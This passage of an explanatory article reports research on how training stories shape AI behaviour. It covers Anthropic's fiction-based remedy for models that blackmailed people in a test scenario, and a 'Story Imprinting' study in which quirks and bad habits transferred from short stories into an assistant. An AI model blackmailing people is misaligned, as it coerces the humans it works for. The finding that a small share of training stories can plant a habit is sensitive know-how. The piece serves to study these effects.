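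As a remedy, Anthropic had a language model write new fiction. The stories, which are not about blackmail, show an AI acting in line with the company's written principles for Claude. Many narrate what the character is thinking as it sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to other documents on Claude's principles reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. In the best result, the documents and stories together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

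This is the clearest case so far of developers changing a technical decision because of science fiction. Its success is somewhat at odds with the failure of the rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*. Anthropic used larger models, and its stories explain the AI's reasons, whereas the companion in the other experiment was often a minor character. Either difference could matter, and Kutasov and colleagues admit they don't know what makes their stories work.

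Good stories helped, but this does not prove that bad stories caused the problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Training without stories about AI also worked. Anthropic trained a model on chats in which it gave people thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and this reduced bad behaviour as much as training on 28 times as much text that closely imitated the test.

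Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in this test. But it changed several parts of its training at once, and it had trained Haiku 4.5 on similar situations, so it's unclear how much the fiction contributed to these results.

### Stories with no machines in them

The worry about HAL depends on a model learning how to behave mainly from characters who are also machines. *Story Imprinting* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Its researchers trained existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on thousands of very short stories about people.

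In one set of stories, helpful characters talk about bees whenever someone tells them not to do something, while dismissive characters talk about crows. After training on these stories, the assistant picked up the same habit in ordinary conversations, talking about bees more often than crows. It seemed to learn most from the characters who resembled it. Other stories had characters whose body language suggested that they disliked spreadsheets, though they never said so. These stories made the assistant less likely to choose spreadsheet work. Bad habits transferred as well as silly ones, even when fewer than 2% of the stories showed them.

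The resemblance could be surprising. When the researchers gave some characters a mug or sweatshirt from a famous university and others one from a less famous university, the assistant adopted the first group's quirk in 49.6% of conversations and the second group's in 21.7%. In early tests, however, the assistant did not pick up significantly more from stories about AIs than from stories about humans.

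If ordinary training works the same way, a novel about a polite, learned family doctor who poisons his patients might harm a model's behaviour more than another film about Skynet would. This is still speculation, because the researchers' stories had hardly any plot and repeated the same behaviour far more often than the books in a library do. The effect also became substantially weaker when the researchers mixed the stories into text more like real pretraining data.
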